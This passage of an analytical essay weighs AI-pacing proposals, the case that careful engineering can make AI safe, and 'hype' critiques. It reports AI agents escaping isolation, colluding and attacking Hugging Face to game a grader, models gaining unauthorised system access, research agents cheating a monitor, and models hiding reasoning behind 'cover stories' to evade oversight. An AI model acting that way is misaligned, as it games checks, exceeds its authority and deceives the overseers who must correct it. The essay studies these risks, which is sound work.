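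Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common limits on the pace of progress across democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second requires cooperation from its competitors and help from the government, and the third requires cooperation from China. Amodei has since welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which would not slow AI development.

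In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security projects, has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some new models.

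Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and it doesn't apply to safety research.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is ready. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. That makes the announcement less of a sacrifice than it first appeared, but the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

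The delay postpones one training run and does not limit how fast Anthropic moves afterwards. If METR is right that the company's progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. The pause therefore sacrifices more progress, but the company could also make up the lost ground sooner. Amodei says Anthropic has made larger sacrifices before. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

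Other powerful people don't want a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg and Huang would rather rely on existing law and incentives, and Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported. Trump's opposition matters most, because US companies would need the government's help to coordinate legally and to enforce limits on any rival that refused to accept them.

### What rivals did while Anthropic waited

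OpenAI made the clearest sacrifices of any rival, though its own safety failures left it little choice. It paused work on its most capable models in September, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI could see the problem with this model from its own tests, without Anthropic's example.

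Google's response is harder to interpret. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, but on September 30, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Access was restricted at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google may have slowed work that outsiders can't see, but Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that its models increasingly help to build their successors doesn't suggest that it has.

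Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Zuckerberg cited this as evidence that companies don't need to coordinate. His example shows that a company will sometimes wait when it has concerns about its own model, but not that it will wait when only its competitors' models are dangerous or when it would lose its lead by waiting. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a rival that keeps working during Anthropic's six-week delay could close a substantial part of the gap by January.

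## The argument that careful engineering can make AI safe

Slowing down reduces the danger only if developers can use the extra time to make AGI safe. Amodei believes they can, but Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that nobody can do it with today's methods. Both sides can cite events from 2026 to support their view.

### How engineers make dangerous machines safe

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which pointed to fatigue as the cause. Designers changed how they built aircraft, and flying eventually became one of the safest ways to travel.

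AI developers can work in the same way. They build a model, test it, fix what goes wrong and start again. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers need constant contact with real models, because those who only theorise may dwell on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It expected to change its plans as it learned, and admitted that it therefore couldn't guarantee success.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is an example of this method. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it broadened its tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Its automated audit put the model through about 2,000 scenarios. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), Opus 5.5 tried to get around the limits on its behaviour about 85% less often than two recent models. The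 attempts Anthropic confirmed were all minor, and the model itself reported them.

The company ran this test on its own product, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Improvement in one respect can also hide decline in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that when the model worked as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

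If a model has 100 flaws and each round of testing removes half of those that remain, fewer than one is left after seven rounds, on average. But if three of the flaws appear only when a model is powerful enough to do enormous damage, tests on weaker models will never find them. Much of the dispute over whether careful engineering can make AI safe is about whether such flaws exist.

### Letting AI do the safety research

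AI could run many more rounds of testing than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and described it in a short paper before they saw any results. Each agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed:

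(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

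For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In one follow-up, agents that trained against a single test found no methods that worked on other tests, so the variety of tests mattered.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

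A significant improvement can still leave most of a problem unsolved. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

One experiment used a weaker model to improve a stronger one, because developers hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it did not measure the model's overall alignment.

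A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

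All of this depends on having a test for each failure. Nobody has a test for failures that no model has shown yet, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Three scenarios for how hard the problem is

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, the techniques available at the time are largely sufficient for safety. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The main dangers would then be misuse and other harms that even an obedient system can cause.

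In the *intermediate* scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Gradual improvements to existing techniques might be enough. If the problem is somewhat harder, success may depend on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations and what they do.

In the *pessimistic* scenario, nobody can control or choose the values of a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also allows for a nearly pessimistic case, in which the world would have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

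The optimistic scenario is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026, when agents whose training went well beyond the techniques of 2023 still broke into other companies' systems. The other two scenarios are much harder to tell apart. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until someone builds a very powerful system.

A person might give a 30% chance to the pessimistic scenario, in which the safety problem can't be solved. They might expect the next model to pass its safety audit with a probability of 90% in that scenario and 95% otherwise. If the model passes, their 30% should fall only to about 29%, because they expected a pass either way. Tests whose results should differ more between the scenarios would provide better evidence.

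| Test | Encouraging result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the last model's safety methods on a more capable one** | They work about as well | They fail without warning |
| **Plant a hidden aim in a model and ask auditors to find it** | They nearly always succeed | They miss it more often as models improve |
| **Compare a model's conduct when it does and doesn't suspect a test** | No difference | It behaves better when it suspects one |
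| **Give an aligned model long training on unrelated tasks** | It stays aligned | Its good conduct wears off |

The results with larger models are mildly encouraging on the first test, though the largest model was far from superhuman. Chen and colleagues didn't run the last test.

### The argument that there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this approach will fail when people need it most. They point out that training doesn't let a developer choose a system's aims, because many different aims could produce the same good scores. For example, a waiter who likes people and a waiter who wants tips may be equally polite until the customer has paid. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who invent sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy.

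The best reply is that developers have far more control over a model than evolution had over brains. Evolution involved no inspection of brains, and mistakes couldn't be corrected before the next generation. Developers can choose all the training data, test the model in thousands of situations and retrain it. They may not need to get its aims exactly right, as long as it accepts correction. The automated researchers' success on unseen tests supports this reply, but those tests measured behaviour, and a model can behave well for reasons other than having the intended aims.

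Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that success with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A weak model that misbehaves gets caught, but a much more capable one could detect that it was being tested and behave well until nobody could stop it. Anthropic makes a similar point with chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but not the other way around.

Optimists answer that developers will approach superintelligence gradually. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can check whether their safety methods still work and stop if the methods begin to fail. This is reassuring only if the failures show up before the models are dangerous. A model's behavior might change little over ten generations and then change sharply in the first one that could get away with disobedience. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR found, it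 is also getting harder to study each model before the next one arrives.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first failure of a powerful enough system can't be corrected. The Comet's designers could learn from the crashes because the deaths were limited to people on board. A space probe is a closer comparison, since engineers can test its parts for years but usually can't repair it after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many probes have failed despite this testing, and that a powerful AI, unlike a probe, might try to outwit its engineers.

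Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who often disagrees with Yudkowsky, responds to this in his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argues that people can learn from earlier attempts even if they have to succeed on the first one that really matters. Whether a failure is fatal also depends on the defences around the system. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be hostile, and design monitoring and restrictions that should still contain it. They test these protections with models that deliberately try to cause harm. This approach gives developers another chance after alignment fails, but only while the monitors can understand what the system is doing.

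The argument holds only if all three of its parts are true. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 34%. At 95% each, it would be about 86%. The replies are strong enough to undermine the near-certainty in the book's title. But even the lower figure is far above the "very small" risk Amodei promises, so he needs to show that at least one part is very probably false.

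### What the impossibility proofs show

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think people could solve alignment if they had enough time. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that nobody can keep control of a superintelligence, however long they prepare.

He bases part of his case on mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This result also rules out a perfect detector of harmful programs. An engineer could take any harmless program *P* and write a second program that runs *P* and then launches a missile. The second program does harm only if *P* stops, so a perfect detector would reveal whether *P* stops, which Turing proved no program can always do.

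The proof is sound, but it concerns a method that must give the right answer for every possible program. Developers need only one safe system, and they can choose a design they are able to check. Turing's result also means that no method can correctly predict, for every possible autopilot program, whether it will crash, yet engineers certify autopilots by keeping the programs simple enough to test and analyse. A checker may also return "don't know", and the developer can then reject the program.

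Frontier models are a poor fit for this solution because nobody designs their weights to be easy to check. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can currently prove such a model safe, but that is a limit of today's methods, and no theorem rules out better ones.

Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict what something smarter than them will do. An amateur can confidently predict that a chess champion will win, but not the champion's next move. In the same way, if people knew a superintelligence's aims, they might know what it would achieve without knowing how.

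His strongest point may be that control would have to last forever. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be about 63%. But if safety improved enough to halve the yearly risk each year, starting from 1%, the total risk over all time would be only about 2%. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk keeps falling, which can't be determined mathematically.

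### Why complex organisations have accidents

Even if a safe design exists, an organisation still has to build and run it without serious mistakes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents no matter how hard people try to prevent them.

Perrow studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident happened because faults that were each manageable alone combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and faster than the operators could understand.

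Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next. Extra safety devices can make these systems less safe because they add complexity. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* quotes a former OpenAI safety employee who wants help from nuclear and aviation experts to "ensure that no single machine failure or human error would result in tragedy". Perrow would have said this is not enough, because the worst accidents result from several failures at once.

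Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together once in a million cases. But if a shared weakness disables all three once in a thousand cases, they will fail together about a thousand times as often. AI developers often use one model to monitor another. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor, so the two could have shared a blind spot.

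Other researchers found that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents. Crews on American aircraft carriers, for example, train constantly, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near-disasters that he sided mostly with Perrow, although no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

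Perrow's theory is a good reason to expect accidents with AI, but not to expect every accident to be catastrophic. It also suggests loosening the coupling so that people have time to notice a failure and intervene. A company could keep agents on separate networks, limit how fast they can act, or wait before letting a new model help build the next one. Each of these slows the company down, which is a disadvantage when its competitors are close behind.

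### The incidents of 2026

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and published its findings on August 26. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

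The agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Amodei writes that they sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had internet access because another company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

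A fourth incident at Anthropic happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The company had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed a set of them. Anthropic found the incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so outside scrutiny helped uncover a failure that the company's own search had missed.

Anthropic has had lapses outside testing too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path to some Anthropic models that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Claude Mythos Preview was available through it without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

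OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company announced on November 18 that the model was late because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI has also introduced Control Room, a system that lets its staff watch the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly.

These cases are evidence about two different questions, whether companies are careful enough now and whether anyone could be.

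| Event | What it suggests about current practice | What it suggests about the underlying problem |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** | OpenAI failed to isolate them | Agents can pursue a score together in ways nobody intended |
| **Anthropic's July disclosures** | Nobody noticed that the models were online | Models may go too far when nothing stops them |
| **Anthropic's missed incident** | Its search was incomplete | Little |
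| **The UK test of Mythos 5** | Little, since the testers chose to give it access | The model exceeded its authority even though the set-up worked as planned |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra's delay** | OpenAI's tests worked | Training a capable model to respect limits is still difficult |

The incidents are mainly evidence against current practice. Configuring the tests correctly would have prevented some of them, and it isn't necessary to run 1,200 hackers on a network they can escape. These failures came from carelessness, so they don't refute the claim that sufficiently careful engineering can make AI safe.

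These failures have some bearing on what is possible. The attack on Hugging Face and the UK test are what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect if training rewards results without determining a system's aims. The companies that had these failures also talk about safety more than most. If even they can't be careful enough, the claim that AGI can be built safely could be true but of no practical use. On the other hand, iteration can work only when failures are visible and survivable. These appeared while people could still correct them, and Anthropic has already built new tests from real incidents.

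### How Anthropic rates the danger

Anthropic publishes its own estimate of the risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. It raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, and gave Opus 5.5 the same rating three weeks later.

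Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", The Next Web reports. Anthropic deserves credit for not keeping the better rating. But the rating is a word rather than a number, so nobody can tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. This claim is especially important because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the claim were false.

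Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judges that two of these, taken alone, make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, one piece of evidence that cuts the odds to a fifth would lower it to about 5%, and a second would lower it to about 1%. But if both pieces could be wrong for the same reason, the second adds much less. A model that recognised tests and hid its aims could produce misleading evidence for several of the four reasons at once, and the company acknowledges as a limitation of its report that its models may be more aware of testing than it believes.

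Outside graders have been harsher about preparations for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the eight companies got more than a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The institute is not neutral, since it is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the grades predate all the incidents above. The grades are based on what companies do and disclose, so they can't show whether better plans would work.

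### Doubts inside the companies

In late November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told a reporter that their companies' unreleased models might be too dangerous to release. Unlike employees in July, they did not sign a public statement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

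According to these sources, many employees no longer think the most powerful internal models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the sources think researchers will find a solution, some want the companies to stop training new models, and others would keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products based on them.

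The sources name two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and as models improve, they get better at passing by cheating. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but the sources say the most advanced models now sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a harmless-sounding "cover story" for the people watching.

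*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), an earlier paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, explains how this can happen. The researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without writing down the plan. They advised against training directly on a model's reasoning, even though this leaves some bad behaviour uncorrected. Monitoring could therefore remain useful if every developer followed this advice, but a developer that penalised suspicious reasoning would appear safer while becoming less safe.

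Inc. Russia notes that outsiders can't check the employees' account because the models are secret. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources know these models far better than outsiders do, and many would presumably earn more if the companies released the models. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the hardest safety work was still to come. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the spokesperson is right that internal models can be unsafe, which weakens the case for simply keeping powerful models private.

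### The missing argument

Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", meaning that developers can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by doing their jobs well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he objects that Amodei never explains why this should remain true for a superintelligence.

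Amodei names precautions that developers can take, and he expects AI systems to be among the best defences against other, dangerous ones. But listing precautions doesn't show that they will be enough.

Amodei has promised to stop if safety proves impossible, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume that Anthropic would find out in time. Anthropic's 2023 essay supports his doubt, warning that signs that safety is impossible might be sudden and hard to spot.

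The best defence of Amodei is that nobody can produce a full safety argument for a system that doesn't exist, and that his company publishes detailed arguments about existing ones. Anthropic openly reported that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It judged them acceptable for that model but wrote that the same standard "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It also wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping the risk low. Amodei's confidence depends on that path, but he has not yet explained in comparable detail how it leads to a safe superintelligence.

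Critics also doubt that the extra year or two Amodei has in mind would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI's help. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks success probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

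Lifland and his colleagues used their forecasting model to estimate how much delay Amodei's measures would cause. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to the wait throughout. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low, and all the estimates depend on an uncertain model of how quickly AI can improve itself.

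## The objection that the claims serve the companies that make them

The people who say that AI will transform the world, and that they can build it safely, are also selling it. Critics tend to combine four complaints under the word "hype". They say that AGI isn't a proper scientific goal, that today's methods can't reach it, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that both the promises and the warnings make the companies money. These complaints need separate answers, and the first two are hard to reconcile, because if the term AGI has no clear meaning, nobody can be sure that today's methods won't reach it.

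### Whether AGI means anything

The AI Now Institute dates the term AGI to 1997, when it described an alternative to expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules in one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI adopted the term in the 2010s and, according to the institute, later made it central to their marketing. Its meaning stretched so far that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, cited by the institute, defined AGI as AI that could create $100 billion in profits. That definition depends on profit rather than ability, so a mediocre system with enough advertising might meet it.

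Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that this vagueness damages the science. Researchers who disagree about the goal can't agree on whether an experiment has brought it closer, so a company can present a good score on almost any test as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather the field pursue several specific goals. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), rejecting the idea of a single all-purpose intelligence, the attribution of motives to machines, and the assumption that enough intelligence brings unlimited power.

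The best reply is to stop using the term "general intelligence." Karnofsky defines transformative AI by what a system would have to do, such as the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, and a person can predict that without a theory of general intelligence. Machines can also be dangerous without human motives, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a test score. Mueller's point about power is harder to dismiss, because a system that could do every office job might still be unable to take over an army.

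In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. A better definition of AGI would not remove this problem. An engineer can test a bridge against the heaviest traffic it will carry, but a system meant to do anything has no comparable set of conditions to test. A developer could test a model for particular jobs and restrict it to them, but this would show only that the model was safe for those jobs, not that AGI is safe.

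### Whether today's methods can reach it

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". He thinks companies use the idea of recursive self-improvement to avoid explaining how they would build one. Many researchers shared his doubts about scaling, at least until recently. In a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers, cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

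Yann LeCun has given a mathematical reason in his lectures. A language model writes one token at a time, and each mistake becomes part of the text from which it continues. If every token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 tries.

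Agents now routinely write far more than that during a single job and often finish it correctly, because they can correct most of their mistakes. A model can run its program, see it crash and fix the fault. The formula also doesn't set a fixed limit, since halving *e* roughly doubles the length a model can manage. In under a year, METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. LeCun is right, though, that reliability falls as tasks get longer.

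The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models cope badly with problems unlike those in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, because it puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with extra software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Marcus can also point to the gap between the two scores, since he has argued for years that neural networks need other kinds of software around them.

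Before these results, the AI Now Institute objected that such tests mostly measure a narrow ability to answer closed questions, and cited Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, who complained that they reward obedient students rather than original thinkers. This criticism has held up better than predictions of low scores. But some of this year's results didn't come from exam questions. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

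This makes flat denials that today's methods lead to AGI much less convincing than they were in 2025, but it doesn't prove them wrong. The sceptics may still be right that scaling alone is not enough, since the companies no longer depend on scaling alone. Whether reinforcement learning and tools count as "present methods" or as some of the innovations Newport thinks are missing depends partly on how those terms are defined.

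### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that people are discussing extinction again while armies already use AI to kill. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a similar case in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats AI's boosters and doomsayers as believing the same exaggerated account of what AI can do. The AI Now Institute adds that warnings can backfire by convincing people that the product is powerful, which leads more of them to adopt it.

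Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

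That is good evidence that people don't simply stop fearing one harm when they start fearing another. But a legislature has limited time, and a committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction can't spend it on surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislatures, newsrooms or research budgets. Present harms still get attention, though, as the lawsuits against OpenAI by eight states and many families show. The two kinds of concern also overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was an actual break-in at a company, and it is also some of the best evidence about loss of control.

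The promise of AGI may be a bigger distraction than the fear of it. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He argued that the world should build more data centres despite their emissions, because people aren't organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Almost any present harm looks small beside a benefit that large, and people who make this argument don't have to say when the benefit will arrive.

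Newport thinks the companies distract themselves too, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about what they damage on the way. He blames this attitude for OpenAI's reckless hacking test. He also says that the more he talks to sources connected to the companies, the more he believes the companies' commitment to these ideas is real. If so, the leaders aren't simply making up a story to sell chatbots, though they may be badly wrong.

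### What a motive can and can't show

A mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes are failing will earn money if she believes him. That is a good reason to ask a second mechanic, but not to assume the brakes are fine.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral expert would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a warning from that expert should raise the estimate to about 69%. A company that profits from sounding powerful might warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If the company would warn about every model, the estimate should stay at 20%. The company's motive alone is no reason to lower the estimate below 20%.

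Critics have interests too. David Sacks, who calls the warnings fear-mongering, is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. LeCun runs a company developing a different kind of AI, and Jensen Huang sells AI chips.

Readers should also discount some of the companies' claims more than others. A warning that a product may be uncontrollable advertises its power, but it can also frighten customers and invite regulation. A promise that careful developers can make the risks very small has no such drawback for the company. The safety claim serves the companies much more plainly than the warnings do, although accusations of hype usually concern the warnings.

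### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI warned about recursive self-improvement while both were preparing to sell shares. Marcus says in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. Anthropic's listing on November 19 was the largest on record. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised some $81 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

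Before the sale, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus listing the risks to investors. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that they fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. A chart by Erin Davis in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, whose machines are not thought to threaten civilisation, used 50,400. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that long lists are common. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company described in advance, so lawyers have a reason to include everything.

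Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Its models do a growing share of its safety research, which misaligned behaviour could undermine. It said that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A company that only wanted to seem powerful would hardly need to admit this.

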